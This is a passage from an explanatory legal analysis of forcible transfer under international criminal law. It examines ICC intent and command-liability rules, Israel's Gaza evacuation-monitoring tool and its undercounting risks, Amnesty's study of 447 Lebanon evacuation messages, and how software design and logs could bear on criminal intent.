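The accused must normally have acted with intent and knowledge. In the *Lubanga* case (2014), the ICC's appeals judges held that a person who did not aim for a result must at least have foreseen it as virtually certain. Negligence is therefore not enough, though it can support a homicide charge in some countries. But the accused need not have meant to keep people away forever, as the *Stakić* judges also held.

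An officer who orders a town to leave intends people to go, so the argument is usually about whether there was a lawful reason. Human Rights Watch says that an occupying power must prove it had one. In a criminal trial, however, the prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that there was none, so a strong human rights report may not lead to a conviction.

Two convictions, neither involving software, show what judges have accepted as proof of forcible transfer. After Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica in 1995, they bused out women, children and elderly people. The Yugoslavia tribunal found in *Krstić* (2001) that no military threat remained and that the evacuation was the goal itself. In 2019 the ICC convicted Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese militia commander, of ordering displacement and of forcible transfer, among other crimes.

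### Commanders, ministers and suppliers

A person can be guilty of a crime by ordering, encouraging or assisting it, as well as by committing it. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, military commanders are also responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control. The prosecutor must show that a commander knew or should have known of the crimes, failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them, and thereby contributed to them. The standard is higher for civilian superiors, such as ministers, who must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

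Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes, and a program is not a subordinate. If a lieutenant honestly relies on a program's faulty recommendation and clears a town without a lawful reason, the lieutenant may lack the required intent. The general then arguably has no liability under Article 28, because no subordinate committed a crime, even if the general ignored repeated reports that the program was faulty. The prosecutor would have to show that the general personally committed or ordered the crime, for example by keeping the program in use while knowing that it would lead troops to clear towns without a lawful reason.

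The ICC can try a supplier's staff but not the company. Under the final text of the prosecutor's policy on digital crimes, quoted in ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *International Criminal Court explains how it will investigate and prosecute* (2025), the office may warn companies or employees that it believes they are involved. Such a warning could make it harder for an engineer to claim ignorance later. Under Article 25, a person who assists a crime is usually guilty only if they act "for the purpose of" facilitating it, which few engineers do. But a person who contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose can be guilty if they know that the group intends the crime. ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025) suggests that this second form of liability might be especially effective.

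### The Gaza monitoring tool

On 13 October 2023, six days after Hamas-led groups attacked southern Israel, the Israeli military told more than a million people in northern Gaza to move south within 24 hours. It used a digital system to monitor whether they had left. Human Rights Watch pieced together how the system worked from press reports, officials' statements and data that the military had apparently published by mistake.

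The system divides Gaza into 620 blocks and colours each one according to how many residents have left. It tracks more than one million mobile phones, mainly by working out which cell towers each phone can reach. Officers told journalists that the map helped determine what the military could do in each place and which weapons it would use. The system's known functions are tracking and counting, and Human Rights Watch does not establish that it uses machine learning.

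In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found related data in the source code of the military's evacuation website. For each block, the data included population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census, movements of people, Israeli military presence, the number of attacks and the surnames of the largest extended families.

A phone can disappear from tracking data even though its owner has not left. Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza, Gaza's only power station had stopped, and much of the telephone network was damaged. An invented example shows how undetected phones and an outdated census can combine to produce an undercount. The old census counted 3,000 residents in a block, but 4,000 people now live there with 1,900 phones. After an evacuation order, 800 people stay. They have 380 phones, half of which have no charge, so the system detects 190. That is 10% of the original number of phones,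 so the system estimates that 10% of the census population, or 300 people, remain. An officer planning a strike would therefore expect fewer than half the civilians who are actually there.

The people such a system misses are often those least able to leave. If a son takes the family's only phone south while his grandparents stay at home, the system counts the whole household as gone. It can therefore overstate how many people left after an evacuation order.

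A safer design would treat a missing phone's location as unknown. Suppose that 1,000 of the 1,900 phones have reappeared in the south, 190 are still in the block and 710 have disappeared. Between 10% and 47% of the phones could then still be in the block. With an up-to-date population figure, that means roughly 400 to 1,900 people. An officer who saw that range would have to find out more before treating the block as nearly empty.

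Even an accurate colour can mislead about how many people remain. When reporters visited the control room in December 2023, green marked areas that up to 75% of residents had left, according to The Washington Post's *Israel touts civilian warning system, but for Gazans, nowhere is safe* (2023). A green block that once had 4,000 residents could still have 1,000.

Nobody outside the military has shown how much weight officers gave to the map. Human Rights Watch could not confirm the origin or use of the published data, or document when and where the military used the tool, or with what other intelligence. No public evidence links a particular strike to a wrong reading on the map. An officer who had drone footage of people in a "green" block might have ignored the colour.

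Israel says that the evacuations were lawful because armed groups fight from among civilians, and that moving civilians limits the harm to them. An Israeli official told The Washington Post that the orders had saved lives. The orders may have saved many people who left, but that does not settle whether Israel met Article 49's conditions.

Human Rights Watch's 2024 report concluded that Israel's evacuation of civilians in Gaza was unlawful. Drawing on interviews with 39 displaced Palestinians, satellite images and an analysis of the evacuation orders, it found that the military repeatedly bombed evacuation routes and designated safe areas, and that dozens of orders came after the time allowed for leaving had begun. On 1 July 2024, one order covered a district containing the European Hospital. The military clarified the next morning that the hospital was exempt, but its Arabic spokesperson's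 social media accounts did not pass this on, and patients had reportedly begun to flee. Better phone tracking would not have prevented this mistake.

### 447 orders in Lebanon

Amnesty International's *Lebanon* (June 2026) examined 447 messages that the Israeli military's Arabic spokesperson posted to residents of Lebanon on X between 23 September 2024 and 31 May 2026. It sorted them by what each told people to do.

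| Type of message | Number |
|---|---|
| Advance warning about a specific location | 215 |
| Mass evacuation order, 2024 escalation | 36 |
| Mass evacuation order, 2026 escalation | 135 |
| Order not to return | 61 |

The change was clearest in Beirut's southern suburbs, where warnings about specific buildings fell from 107 in 2024 to 15 in 2026, while mass orders rose from none to 27. One order in March 2026 covered everything south of the Zahrani River, about a tenth of the country, where some 800,000 people lived. The military republished it 13 times before a ceasefire in April. Another order, posted at 4:04 a.m., covered 53 villages. A woman from one of them did not see it and found her neighbourhood empty in the morning.

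Three days after the ceasefire, the military published a map of a zone covering 6% of Lebanon and told people not to return to 53 villages. Amnesty International concluded that displacing people from parts of southern Lebanon and stopping them from returning was the war crime of unlawful transfer. *Israel's mass evacuation orders in Lebanon sow panic and fuel humanitarian suffering*, which Amnesty published early in the 2026 escalation, had raised only "serious concerns" that some orders were meant to displace people.

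The military replied that it had issued "advance warnings" and "recommendations", not mandatory orders, and that nothing prohibited Lebanese civilians from going home. The first claim is a serious argument, since truthfully warning people that an area is dangerous does not in itself force them out. It is weaker for the area south of the Zahrani, which the military also said it considered a combat zone, because fear of violence can make a recommendation coercive. The claim about return is hard to reconcile with the map. Twelve days after the military replied, Defence Minister Israel Katz said that forces would stay in "security zones" in Lebanon, Syria and Gaza without a time limit, and that these would be "cleared of local residents".

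The study covers posts on one account, not phone calls or leaflets. The researchers interviewed 18 residents and an aid worker, which is enough to describe what happened to some people but not to show how often it happened. Their classification of which messages counted as orders is reasonable, but a court would consider each message alongside what the military knew that day.

Article 49 protects people in occupied territory, so the argument is strongest where Israeli troops held the ground. It is weaker for a district where evacuation orders came from the air and no soldiers entered. A prosecutor could charge forcible transfer there as a crime against humanity, but would have to prove a widespread or systematic attack on civilians.

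Amnesty International's study does not mention AI or establish that the military used it to write or draw any of the orders. The maps and lists contained misspellings, repetitions and geographical errors, but people make those mistakes too.

### Can software supply intent, or disprove it?

The design of a program can help to prove what its users intended, though the program itself cannot have criminal intent. Chatham House's *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes* (2026) cites Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iran's nuclear programme. Its makers built it to affect industrial control systems, so they could hardly claim that the damage was an accident. Similarly, if officers told evacuation software to minimise the number of civilians in a border strip, without accounting for shelter space or giving a date for return, those settings would be evidence that they wanted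 the strip empty. A program built to keep people away from predicted shelling would suggest a lawful aim, though its users could still abuse it.

Liability is harder to decide when an officer claims to have relied on an AI system's prediction that the area was about to become a battlefield. An honest mistake about the facts can defeat a charge that requires intent. Chatham House similarly concludes that an operator who has little time, cannot check how an AI system reached its result and unknowingly approves a civilian target is unlikely to be guilty of directing an attack against civilians.

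This defence should weaken if a program's forecasts are repeatedly wrong. Suppose it recommends clearing 20 blocks and no fighting comes near 12 of them. The officer can say that the forecast was wrong. If the same thing happens in five more operations and the officer has read the reviews, the officer's claim to have believed the sixth forecast is much less convincing. Even then, the evidence may show only that the officer didn't care whether the forecast was right, which falls short of the knowledge that the ICC requires.

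Records of how officers used the program would often tell a court more than the recommendation itself.

| What the logs show | What a prosecutor would argue | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The order was ready at 4 a.m. and the program ran at 9 a.m. | The recommendation was not the reason | Officers already had good intelligence and wanted a check |
| The program recommended 20 blocks and the order covered 60 | Safety was not the aim | Officers knew about fighting that the program could not see |
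| Staff changed the settings until the program recommended evacuation | The program was a pretext | The original settings contained an error |
| A warning said that the shelters were full | Officers knew that people would suffer | Staying was more dangerous |
| Nobody ran the program again after the fighting stopped | There was no plan for return | Staff were careless or overworked |

None of these records would be enough alone, but several together, repeated over months, could rule out innocent explanations. They could also clear an officer if they showed that staff had checked the forecast, reduced the evacuation area to what the fighting required and reopened each block within days.

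Courts should be careful about turning a program's figures into a legal test. In 2011 the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina partly because some shells had landed more than 200 metres from any military target, which the judges took as a sign of unlawful shelling meant to drive Serbs out. The appeals judges unanimously rejected the 200-metre standard because the evidence did not support it, and acquitted him by three votes to two. A rule that evacuation was "unnecessary" for any block with a risk score below 30% would also lack support unless someone had tested the scores.

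Public statements may matter more than logs. AFP's *Israel minister vows to force out all of Gaza City* (2026) reports that on 22 September 2026 Katz threatened to force out all of Gaza City's residents if anyone abducted an Israeli. Making a million people leave in response to an abduction would not be an evacuation for their security, but the threat was conditional and does not prove why officers issued earlier orders. AFP's *Israeli minister presents plan to remove Gaza population* (2026) reports that earlier that month National Security Minister Itamar Ben Gvir presented a plan for all Palestinians to leave Gaza, starting with 250,000 in the first year. Ben Gvir does not command the army, so a prosecutor would have to link the plan to the people who gave the orders.

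The logs are also hard to obtain. In a human rights case, a court can draw conclusions against a state that withholds records, but a criminal court cannot require the accused to prove their innocence. Prosecutors may have to rely on what armies publish or leak. In 2024 Yale researchers traced 314 Ukrainian children in Russia's adoption and fostering system, partly through online databases that Russian officials had created to find families for them.

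### The ICC's policy and its cases

The ICC prosecutor's office issued its final policy on cyber-enabled crimes on 3 December 2025, according to the American Society of International Law. CADE's *International Criminal Court issues policy clarifying treatment of cyber-enabled crimes* reports that the policy creates no new crimes and that no ICC cases specifically about cyber-enabled crimes were publicly known at the time. The March 2025 draft of the policy explains that software can play a part in a crime without malfunctioning or breaking any national law. Its example is a program that assigns and approves targets automatically, as its designers planned. The same principle could apply to software that chose which villages to clear, though the draft does not say so.

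The draft said little about AI whose effects nobody foresaw, except that the usual rules on intent and mistake would apply. ICCBA, the association of lawyers who work at the court, asked the office to explain how the rules on participation and command apply when AI influences a human decision. The office was probably right not to promise more, because a prosecutor's policy cannot lower a treaty's standard of intent.

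Two ICC cases concern moving civilians by force, though the charges in them do not depend on AI. In March 2023 the court's judges issued warrants for Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, and its children's rights commissioner, Maria Lvova-Belova, over the unlawful deportation and transfer of Ukrainian children. In November 2024 the prosecutor requested a warrant for Myanmar's military leader, Min Aung Hlaing, over the deportation and persecution of the Rohingya.

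The ICC's November 2024 warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, mainly concern starvation, murder, persecution and attacks on civilians, not forcible transfer. A forcible transfer charge may come in another case. In May 2026 the finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, said the prosecutor had sought a warrant against him, according to AhlulBayt News Agency's *Israeli Minister Smotrich Calls for Dismantling Palestinian Authority*. Tehran Times' *ICC refuses to withdraw arrest warrant against Netanyahu* (2026), citing Middle East Eye, lists forced displacement in the West Bank among the alleged crimes. The application is confidential, and judges would have to approve it.

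Israel is not a member of the ICC and argues that the court has no jurisdiction over its nationals. In April 2025 the appeals judges told a lower chamber to reconsider that argument but left the warrants in force (Opinio Juris, *The Appeals Chamber Decides Israel's Appeals*, 2025). In December 2025 they rejected a separate attempt to stop the Gaza investigation (L'Orient Today, *ICC rejects Israeli appeal seeking to suspend ongoing Gaza war probe*, 2025). Two Israeli appeals were still pending in September 2026, when a deputy prosecutor said that the prosecutor's office had not tried to withdraw any warrant. The United States has imposed sanctions on most of the court's leaders, and the ICC cannot hold a trial unless a state arrests the suspect.

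The ICC's jurisdiction over the Lebanon orders is even more limited. In April 2024 Lebanon's government decided to accept the court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory, but it reversed the decision the next month. Unless Lebanon accepts jurisdiction or the UN Security Council refers the situation, the court can try people for displacing civilians within Lebanon only if they are nationals of a state that accepts its jurisdiction, such as a commander with a second nationality. National courts could try suspects of any nationality, because the Geneva Conventions require every state to search for people suspected of grave breaches, including unlawful transfer, and either try them or hand them over.
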